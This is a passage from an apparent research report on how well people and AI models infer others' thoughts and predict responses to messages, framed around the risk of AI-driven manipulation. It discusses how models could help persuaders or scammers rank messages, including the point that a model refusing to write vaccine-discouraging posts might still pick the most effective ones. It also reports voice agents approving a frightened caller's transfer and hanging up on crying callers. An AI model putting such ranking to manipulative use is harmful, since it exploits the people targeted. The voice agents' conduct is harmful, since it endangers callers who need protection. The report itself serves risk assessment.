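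Watching the speaker does little to help people detect lies. Accuracy was 50.5% from silent video, 53% from sound alone and 54% from both together. The psychologist Paul Ekman had predicted that the body would reveal lies more readily than the face, because people control their faces better. But judges who saw only the body did no better than those who saw only the face, and both groups were close to guessing.

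Newer results are no better. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people to judge true and invented accounts of bad experiences. Participants correctly identified 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the lies, an average of just under 49%. Whether they received video, sound or a transcript made no significant difference. Most people are more confident than these results justify. In *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, 77% of participants said they could detect lies.

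People score low at detecting lies largely because they tend to believe what others tell them. *In their own words*, a paper about fraud victims, explains that this habit is usually sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. It also means that a liar can often succeed without being able to tell when the target is growing suspicious. The similar results for video and transcripts also suggest that people lose little protection when they can't see who is trying to deceive them.

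People do much better at forming certain first impressions. Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), in *Half a Minute*, showed observers silent clips of university teachers, totalling 30 seconds for each teacher. The observers' ratings correlated strongly with the end-of-term evaluations by the teachers' own students. Ratings based on only a few seconds of video also predicted the evaluations to some extent. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, describe a similar result with teachers as the observers. After watching unfamiliar pupils for 30 seconds, they judged the pupils' stable characteristics about as accurately as teachers do in ordinary classrooms.

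These findings are compatible with the low scores on Ickes's test. A teacher's warm or energetic manner shows in much of what they do, so a short sample can be enough to judge it. A thought about what to have for dinner may last two seconds and leave no visible trace. A persuader could learn a lot about someone's general manner in the first half-minute and still not know why that person had just gone quiet.

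### Asking instead of imagining

Common advice for understanding people is to put yourself in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They had people judge emotions from faces, spot lies and fake smiles, or predict a partner's preferences, and told some of them to adopt the other person's perspective. Doing so didn't make them more accurate overall, but it sometimes made them more confident. Getting the other person's view directly, through conversation, did help.

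Imagining what someone thinks gives the observer no new information, though an expert sometimes already knows enough. Schroeder and colleagues describe a maths lesson in which a pupil labelled the point ¾ on a number line as ⅞. The teacher, Deborah Ball, recognised the common mistake of counting all the marks on the line instead of starting from zero. But nobody could have been sure without hearing the pupil's reasoning, which a classmate promptly asked for. Human persuaders in the planning theory of mind game also tend to ask questions when the target's beliefs are hidden.

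Asking someone works less well when a truthful answer would be awkward, as it often is when people want to know what that person thinks of them. Chicago Booth's *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* describes a way to test how well people guess instead: a person predicts how much each member of a group likes them, and researchers compare the predictions with the members' actual ratings. *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby, Cooney and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test with pairs of strangers who had just talked for a few minutes. On average, people underestimated how much the other person had liked them. Students who lived together made the same mistake for months.

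Because people usually underestimate, an observer could reduce this error by adjusting every guess upwards, without noticing any additional cues. It is easier to teach a machine a statistical tendency like this than to teach it to notice hesitation.

### Whether faces show emotion

Many people would expect the face to be the best guide to what someone feels, and Ekman's research did much to support that idea. In the late 1960s, Ekman and colleagues showed photographs of posed expressions to people in several countries, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea, some of whom had very little contact with outsiders. The Fore participants heard a short story, such as one about a man whose child had died, and picked the face that matched it. They chose the expected face far more often than chance, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Ekman concluded that a few basic emotions have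 expressions that people recognise everywhere.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) argued that agreement about which emotion a posed face shows doesn't establish what people's faces do when they feel that emotion. Their review of a large body of research found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but usually express anger in some other way. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused.

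An invented example shows how much this limits a reader of faces. Suppose someone scowls 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time when not, and is angry for 10% of a conversation. A scowl then raises the chance that they are angry from 10% to 40%. Anyone who treated every scowl as anger would be wrong more often than right, and would also miss 70% of the angry moments.

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on the other side. The study used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations, such as weddings or sports events, across much of the world. But the network had learned from human labels, so the study shows the situations in which people make faces that viewers would call amused or triumphant, not what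 those people felt.

Faces probably carry some information, but much less than tests with posed photographs suggest. Hall and Schmid Mast note that studies reporting high accuracy for nonverbal cues typically use posed expressions or ones chosen because they are easy to judge. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) also tested 101 people in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, and found that those who were good at recognising expressions were at best slightly better than others at inferring unspoken thoughts and feelings.

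The same problem applies to software that is supposed to read emotions from a camera. A system trained on labelled photographs learns which word viewers would attach to a face. It could score perfectly on a test made from similar photographs and still be mostly wrong about what people actually feel. Better cameras wouldn't fix this, but knowing what had just happened and what the person had said would probably help, as it does for people.

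### How high the human bar is

Almost all adults routinely meet a high standard of timing and coordination in conversation, but reaching it takes years, and five-year-olds still leave gaps of around a second. A voice system that started planning its reply only after the speaker fell silent would have trouble keeping up. Its pauses could also mislead listeners, because English speakers start to suspect an unwelcome answer after a gap of about 600 milliseconds.

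Matching people at inferring thoughts takes much less accuracy. A system would equal the average stranger by scoring about 20% on Ickes's test and 54% on lie detection. Most of the useful information for both tasks is in the words. Matching a close friend would be harder, mainly because the friend has years of shared history with the person.

These scores understate how well people manage in practice, because test-takers usually can't ask questions. In a live exchange, people have the chance to discover that they were wrong. The Lego instructors didn't need to know what the builders were thinking, as long as they could see a block in the wrong place and say so. In a conversation with a patient partner, one more question may be enough to correct a bad guess. But a live exchange doesn't by itself make people more perceptive. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*,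 observers judged another person's pain equally well over a video call and from a recording.

Human manipulators work within the same limits. Ickes told Bye that researchers disagreed about whether psychopaths, who are often exceptionally good at manipulating people, would be unusually accurate or unusually poor at reading thoughts, and that nobody yet had the data to settle it. If manipulators need only ordinary accuracy, the first premise of the limiting argument is too strong, because a rough reading of the target and a willingness to keep adjusting would be enough.

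## What models infer and predict about people from text

Researchers have tested how well language models understand people from text without a live conversation. In one kind of test, they ask models about characters in short stories. In another, they ask models to predict how real people will answer a survey or behave in an experiment. Models now do very well on the stories. They also predict a group's average response well, but they are much worse at predicting what one particular person will do.

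### Stories about false beliefs

The best-known written test comes from research on children, who according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) develop the ability it measures between the ages of about four and six. It checks whether someone can keep track of a belief that they know to be wrong. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reproduces a version that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave to language models. It goes like this:

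1. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school.
2. While John is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work.
3. John comes back, not knowing what happened in the room.
4. Where will John look for the cat?

The correct answer is "basket", because John doesn't know that Mark moved the cat to the box. A reader who answers from their own knowledge will say "box" and get it wrong. If Mark had left the cat in the basket, a reader who ignored John's beliefs would still have answered correctly, so you couldn't tell from the test whether the reader had considered them.

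GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave "basket" a probability of 98%. Kosinski concluded that models of the time did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should have changed the answer. In one version, the containers were a glass chest and a transparent plastic box, so John could see the cat as soon as he walked in. GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that he would think it was in the chest, where he had left it. It also gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. In another story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam would expect chocolate even if she couldn't read, and even if she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

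Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy ones. GPT-3.5 may similarly have learned that characters in this kind of story look in the wrong place.

However, people also struggle with the altered stories. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), 757 people were given the stories and failed on half of the alterations. It isn't clear why. People and models might both be following a familiar script, or they might forget that John can see through glass.

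Strachan and colleagues compared 1,907 people with GPT-4 (from 2023), GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on five kinds of test. They wrote new items for the published tests so that a model couldn't succeed just by repeating answers from its training data. People and models were almost perfect on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining odd remarks in short stories, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

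In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, though the expected answer is no. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference but usually didn't commit to it when asked directly. By contrast, LLaMA2-70B scored almost 100% on the original questions, but the right answer to those was always that the speaker didn't know. Follow-up tests suggested that the model was biased towards saying that characters don't know things.

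Later models are harder to trick. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models cope better with altered stories if they reason in writing before answering. In that reasoning, they sometimes note that the item is a classic false-belief test, so recognising the test may still explain some of their success. *OmniToM* (2026) requires models to label the beliefs in a story, not just give a single answer. The 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were scored out of 100 on labelling the type of content in each belief. Depending on the kind of story, GPT-5 scored between 73 and 87, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 73 and 92.

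### Tests of emotional intelligence

Knowing where someone will look for an object is of limited use to a persuader, who usually cares more about what people feel. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five published tests of emotional intelligence in December 2024 and January 2025. The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365 and DeepSeek's V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

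Some questions are about what a person feels. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Others are about what to do. For example, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker is due in a meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and telling him the meeting is extremely important.

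The 25-point lead probably overstates how much better the models would understand a real colleague. The human participants were mostly students, with some university staff and online workers. More importantly, the right answers come from experts or psychological theories. A model trained on a lot of psychology can give the answer the theory predicts for someone in Alfonso's position, but a real person in that position might be worrying about who the next supervisor will be.

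The models may also have seen some of the questions before, because the full question lists for several of the tests are public. But memory doesn't easily explain the second half of the study, in which Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult as the originals.

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, used the test with the Alfonso question and found a smaller gap. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 80%, 73% and 71%, while psychology students had averaged 71% in earlier research. All three models had perfect scores on a test about white lies, double bluffs and other tricky remarks. They scored far above the human groups, but those groups were children.

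Picking the best option from a list is also easier than finding the right words. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tests perception, understanding and interaction separately and finds that models are uneven across them. The researchers scored free replies with an AI judge that they had checked against professional counsellors. They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because it marked down replies that were correct but formulaic. People tend to find such replies stiff, and a multiple-choice test can't detect that problem.

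### What the written tests leave out

The writer of a test story has already picked out the cues that matter. In one of the emotional intelligence questions, the test-taker reads that Rachel is at a concert, that her heart beats faster, that she closes her eyes and that she wishes the moment could last forever, and only has to name her emotions. A test story based on Stokoe's mediation call might say that "the caller was willing to talk but did not want to face her neighbour", which the mediator had to work out from an "mm", a silence and a hedge.

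The model in these tests is also only an observer. It gives one answer and nobody reacts, so a tactless answer has no effect on the story. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can infer a state of mind when the text states the relevant facts, but much weaker evidence that it would notice those facts in a conversation or know what to do about them.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and take actions that bring about a particular belief, rather than just answer questions about a character's false belief. Acting was much harder for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, whose odds of success fell to about an eighth of its odds on the questions. With a drop that large, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would succeed at acting only a little over half the time. The extra difficulty was much smaller for GPT-5, which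 did better than the human participants overall. At least some language models can therefore act on someone's beliefs, though models have had more trouble when they first had to find out what those beliefs were.

### Predicting how groups respond

A persuader also has to predict how a message will affect people, and experiments on real people can check these predictions. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. A text's treatment effect is the difference between the average answers of people who read it and those who didn't.

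In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen during training.

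A correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so it can be high even when the predictions are the wrong size. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the actual effect. In a commentary on the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two, and that averaging in human forecasts improved the results.

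Someone choosing between messages mostly needs to know how they rank, so it does little harm if a model exaggerates every effect. Ranking can also be misused. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to discourage COVID vaccination. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing collection.

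Models have also predicted the results of field experiments, which study what people do in everyday settings. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy across 276 experiments. Accuracy was lower when an experiment involved ethnicity, social norms or an ethical dilemma. *Simulating Public Opinion* identifies the model they used as GPT-4.

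Newer models make better forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans for economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results appeared after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts across 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about one point on an outcome where people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

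The table shows the mean squared error for those papers, a measure that penalises large misses heavily. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Predict no effect every time | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 0.021 |

These forecasts succeeded partly because most effects in economics are small, so even a crude guess is seldom far off. But Astra's squared error was about 40% lower than that of the better crude guess. Its forecasts don't seem to double the size of effects, as GPT-4's did. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the actual results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. Vivalt also found that the models gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, so a persuader would have some idea of which forecasts to trust.

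Developers can also train models specifically to predict people's responses. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Training a model on the individual answers improved its predictions for experiments that were not in the training data. The dataset is a large archive of people's reactions to different messages, but it contains very few conversations.

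### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A model can imitate people's answers closely and still wrongly predict how they respond to a message. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple statistical models fitted to human data. But the simulations' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of the statistical models.

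When the researchers gave the models examples from similar people, the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones, but predictions of the messages' effects got worse in eight out of nine cases.

The errors were largest for behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking environmental action (0.11), compared with at least 0.39 among the people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The models seem to overestimate how much people change what they do when they change their minds. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite way, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. A scammer who relied on these models would judge fairly well which story sounded believable, but poorly which one would get people to pay. Stronger models may well make smaller errors of this kind.

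### The average and the individual

Getting an average right is easier than getting each person right, because individual errors partly cancel out. The table gives an invented example in which five people could each hear one of two messages. The numbers show how far each message would move each person on a 100-point scale.

| Person | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | +10 | 0 |
| Ben | +8 | +2 |
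| Chloe | +6 | −2 |
| Dan | −6 | +8 |
| Esther | −8 | +7 |
| Average | +2 | +3 |

Suppose a model predicts a shift of 2 points for anyone who hears message A and 3 points for anyone who hears message B. Both averages are exactly right, so a campaign that used the model to choose one message for everyone would correctly choose message B. But the model's predictions for individuals who hear message A are wrong by 7.2 points on average. It doesn't predict that message A would annoy Dan and Esther, or that it would suit the other three better than message B. Sending everyone message B gains 3 points per person, while a persuader who knew which message suited each person would gain 7.8.

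A model can partly predict people's views from what it knows about groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, both from 2026, correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a simple statistical model that used only demographic information. But if Amira and Dan are the same age, live in the same town and vote for the same party, a model that knows only those facts will give them both the same message.

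### Simulating a particular person

To predict how individuals will respond, researchers give a model much more information about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

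The twins scored 0.748 on a measure where 1 means a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person. With only basic demographic facts, it scored 0.746, so the twins' hundreds of additional answers made almost no difference.

The extra answers helped the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might guess 3 for both. A model with the full information might guess 3 and 5, which is just as far off for each person but correctly shows who feels less in control. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results.

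The twins were also too rational. They tended to correctly answer factual questions that real people got wrong. They didn't show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it sits between two extremes. They strongly favoured the default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that they were repeating published findings. These errors make the twins less useful to a manipulator, who needs to know where people are irrational.

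*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) got better results with richer information. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, from 2026, to simulate each person. The table shows how often different predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

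| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a realistic ceiling, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Claude Opus 5.5 got about two-thirds of the way from the demographic prediction to that ceiling. Some of that gain came from retrieval, because about a tenth of the answers were stated in the interview. The model inferred others, for example that someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss.

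When the researchers removed a random 80% of each two-hour interview, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a bullet-point summary in place of the full transcript, accuracy was 68.7%, so it depended mainly on what people had said rather than how they had phrased it.

The simulations were poor at predicting people's choices in economic games, where players decide how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger with it. The simulations with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from guessing the group average for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. People's choices were therefore fairly consistent, but the simulations couldn't predict them from two hours of conversation about their lives.

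The difference between the two studies probably has several causes. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked about social and political attitudes, many of which come up naturally in an interview about someone's life. The questions in the twin studies were more varied and often had little to do with the person's earlier answers.

Both studies test whether a model can predict what someone will answer. A persuader needs to predict how much a particular message would change that answer, which neither study measures. This is hard to check even in principle, because nobody can observe how someone who has heard message A would have responded to message B instead. A model could predict someone's opinions well and still be poor at predicting what would change them, which may be one reason why using personal data has brought only small gains in persuasion.

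### Standing in for users

Models also simulate users in conversations, a task closer to predicting reactions as they happen. Developers use these simulated users to test and train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as changing a flight, because real testers are slow and expensive. If a model predicted people's reactions accurately, its simulated users should be about as difficult as real ones.

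Simulated customers are much easier for AI agents to serve than real ones. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service conversations with real people. The same agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when leading 2026 models played the customer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied why the simulated customers are so easy to deal with. They had 451 people act out 165 tasks with an airline or shop assistant, and compared them with 31 simulators on a scale of likeness from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Among the simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest at 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 (both models are from 2025). The simulated customers were too polite and too similar to one another.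 They rarely seemed unsure, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else instead of complaining. The gap may be wider in practice, since people paid to play a customer are probably more patient than someone whose own flight is at stake.

Newer models still reveal too much when they simulate users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 2026, revealed much more at the start and then kept repeating it. Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African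 American Vernacular English.

The models may have learned how an annoyed customer behaves despite these failures. Post-training rewards a chatbot for being clear and helpful, and it may stay that way when it plays someone who is neither. Phan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a small model, with 9 billion weights, to play users. Its training data included conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the chatbot's replies, much like the reports of unspoken thoughts in Ickes's experiments. The researchers also rewarded it for realistic behaviour, such as changing its demands or refusing to clarify them. The model resembled real users more closely than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash did, although those models are far more capable generally.

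This weakens the argument that models can't easily practise dealing with people. An agent that practises on ordinary simulated users will learn to expect customers who explain themselves fully and never lose their temper. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with their more realistic simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested both with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with the more realistic simulator did better with all nine. All nine were AI models, so it's uncertain how much of that advantage would carry over to people.

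## Tests with faces, voices and live speech

A written test already describes a person's behaviour in words. A system that works with sound or video has to pick out that behaviour itself, often while the person is still talking. Current systems do this unevenly. Some can identify fear in a caller's voice when asked, yet respond exactly as they would if the caller sounded calm.

### When the voice contradicts the words

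In June 2026, Bartelds and colleagues reported tests of four commercial realtime voice systems. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and the faster Omni Flash), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2). Each system played the agent in three phone calls where the caller's words pointed to one decision and the way they were spoken pointed to another.

| The system's role | What the caller says | How the caller sounds | What the delivery calls for |
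|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call | It was an accident and everything's fine | Crying | Having someone check on the caller |
| Bank officer verifying an $8,400 transfer | The transfer is authorised, so let it go through | Frightened | Referring the transfer to other staff |
| Recruiter for a food drive | What a fantastic opportunity, sign me up | Sarcastic | Not signing the caller up |

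Each call also had a control version that opened with the same words in a calm or sincere voice. GPT-5.5 wrote the rest of the caller's lines during the call, without stating the emotion, and a speech synthesiser spoke them in the same tone.

Each system handled each version five times, for a total of 120 runs, and did what the words suggested in 119 of them. Half of the runs were controls with no conflict between words and voice. In the other 60, which are more informative, the systems followed the words 59 times. All four systems ended the call with the crying caller every time. The one exception was a run in which GPT Realtime 2 did not approve the frightened customer's transfer, though it approved the transfer in the other four.

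Most of the systems could identify the speaker's tone when asked about it directly. The researchers played them each opening clip on its own, 20 times, and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right every time, on both the emotional clips and the controls. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini also said yes much more often to the emotional clips than to the controls. The weakness of these three systems was mainly in acting on the cue. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash had trouble identifying the tone itself. It described both the frightened and the calm customer as frightened every time. It also called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs, but identified the sarcastic volunteer correctly in only four.

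Telling the systems to pay close attention to how the caller sounded made little difference. It led GPT Realtime 2 to refer more transfers at the bank, but it referred the frightened customer's and the calm customer's equally often, in three of five runs each. It worked better to tell the systems not to approve the transfer on the words alone if the customer's tone suggested pressure. Gemini then referred the frightened customer's transfer in all five runs, GPT Realtime 2 and Omni Plus in four, and Omni Flash in two. Every system still approved the calm customer's transfer in four of five runs.

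With the equivalent instruction, the dispatcher kept the line open for the crying caller in only one of 20 runs, although the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often. A dispatcher that mentions the crying and then hangs up has detected the cue and interpreted it correctly, but failed to act on it. With the sarcastic volunteer, the stronger instruction changed one of 20 decisions, even though the recruiter's basic instructions already included listening for whether the caller really wanted to help.

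These systems don't always use the sound of a voice, even when asked a direct question. When adults read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs. When speakers with various accents read a passage about Italy, it tended to report an Italian accent, and in one case it cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording.

The study is small, with only five runs per condition. A system that refers the frightened customer 45% of the time would still approve the transfer in all five runs about one time in 20. All the speech was synthetic. Five listeners checked it and heard the intended emotion in every emotional clip, but also in 4 of their 15 judgments of the controls. The dispatcher's instructions described the call as short and routine, which may have encouraged it to hang up. Nobody measured what people would have decided in the same position.

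### From hearing to acting

A larger test fills some of these gaps and uses newer systems. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) describes 183 scenarios from 14 industries, each with one fixed transcript and at least two recordings of it. In one, a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. In another, someone who sounds like a child places a bet. In a third, a sobbing debtor offers $40 and says it is everything they have until Friday. For most scenarios, a written rule or established practice governs how the agent should respond to the sound. Mangla tested 28 systems in September 2026, including nine commercial realtime agents.

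Mangla tested whether a system used the sound by comparing its score on the recordings with its score on the written transcripts. He then subtracted the same difference for a pipeline whose language model only reads transcripts. In a hypothetical example, if a system scores 50% on the recordings and 32% on the transcripts, while the pipeline scores 34% and 33%, the system's gain from sound is (50 − 32) − (34 − 33) = 17 percentage points.

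Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test showed a reliable gain. The 23 included seven commercial realtime agents, and of these only Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live showed a reliable gain. The later Gemini 3.8 Live did not. Newer releases within a model family were not reliably better at acting on sound, so ordinary model updates are fixing this weakness slowly, if at all.

When the sound of a call meant the caller needed protection, the systems still went ahead with the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the text pipeline. About 20 volunteers who played the same calls as a game went ahead 18% of the time. The comparison with the volunteers isn't exact, because they knew that the voice mattered but didn't see the written rules that the systems often had.

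The type of emotion made a large difference. Mangla examined the four best systems whose answers about what they heard could be scored, among them Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni. When they correctly identified panic, gasping, grief or other acute alarm, they overruled it 6% of the time. When they correctly identified a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation, slurred speech or sarcasm, they overruled it 52% of the time. All four noticed that an elderly person who said "I'm alright, dear" was slurring, but carried on with a routine check-in. The volunteers also overruled quiet states more often than alarm, but the difference was about half as large.

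This matters for persuasion because reluctant people seldom react as obviously as with a gasp. Stokoe's mediator was helped by an "mm" and a hedge, which are much closer to the quiet states that these systems detect but do not act on.

Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the four systems' success on calls with a cue by only 4 percentage points, while perfect decisions about the cues they already heard would add 28. The 4-point estimate is probably too low. A Gemini model, not a person, approved most of the recordings for the test, so cues that AI systems can't hear may be under-represented. On the whole set, the four systems recognised cues about as well as the volunteers (77% against 79%, after a correction for guessing), but on the 39 cues that human listeners had confirmed, the systems scored 35% against the volunteers' 75%.

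Systems made better decisions when given either a written rule of the form "normally do X, but if the caller sounds Y, do Z" or a written description of how the caller sounded. In scenarios that had originally left the rule unstated, providing both raised the share of emotional calls that Gemini 3.7 Flash handled correctly from 40% to 83%. Across all the calls with a cue, even a text-only model given the description did better than any system that had to rely on the audio.

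The descriptions were unrealistically good, though, because they came from the instructions used to produce the recordings. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to write its own description first, it gained only about 3 points. Its descriptions were often too mild. For example, it described an abusive tirade as "frustrated" but civil, and a sobbing caller as stressed and weary. Speech-recognition software that adds emotion labels to the transcript helped the text pipeline by only about 6 points.

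Bartelds and colleagues describe two explanations for why systems rely more on words than on the voice. Jingyi Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers training a language model on text and adapting it to sound afterwards, so that it may still rely more on words. Jiacheng Pang and colleagues point to the part of the model that converts sound into a form the language model can use. They found that much of the vocal detail disappears in the deeper layers of that part, and that the language model does not use some of what remains.

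Lost detail might explain the results of a system like Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, which often couldn't tell the clips apart, but it can't fully explain why a system that correctly identifies the fear still approves the transfer. The first explanation fits that case better, and it also fits Mangla's finding that the same information influences a model more when it is given in writing.

How this weakness affects a manipulator depends on the plan. A scam that works by rushing people may lose little if the system doesn't respond to the target's fear, and the scammer may even prefer that. A subtler approach suffers more, because the system will keep repeating a pitch after the target's voice has shown that it isn't working. But an operator who knows which reactions matter could write rules for handling them into the system's instructions. Stating a rule was one of the few things that reliably helped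 in these tests.

### Faces and bodies

Video adds cues that a phone call lacks, but in the available tests models often fail to detect them. The broadest comparison, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), used 250 three-second clips of people in everyday situations. At least ten viewers had rated each clip on questions such as whether the people were facing each other, communicating or doing something together. The researchers ran the clips through more than 350 models and checked how well they could predict the viewers' ratings from each model's internal activity. They fitted the predictions on 200 clips and tested them on the other 50.

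Many of the vision models predicted viewers' ratings of the scene's size about as well as possible, given how much viewers disagreed. They did much worse on the social questions. Language models did better on several of these, such as whether people were acting together, but they had the advantage of captions written by people who had watched the clips. Jumbling the words in the captions usually made no difference, which suggests that the language models relied on individual words like "talking" rather than on who did what to whom.

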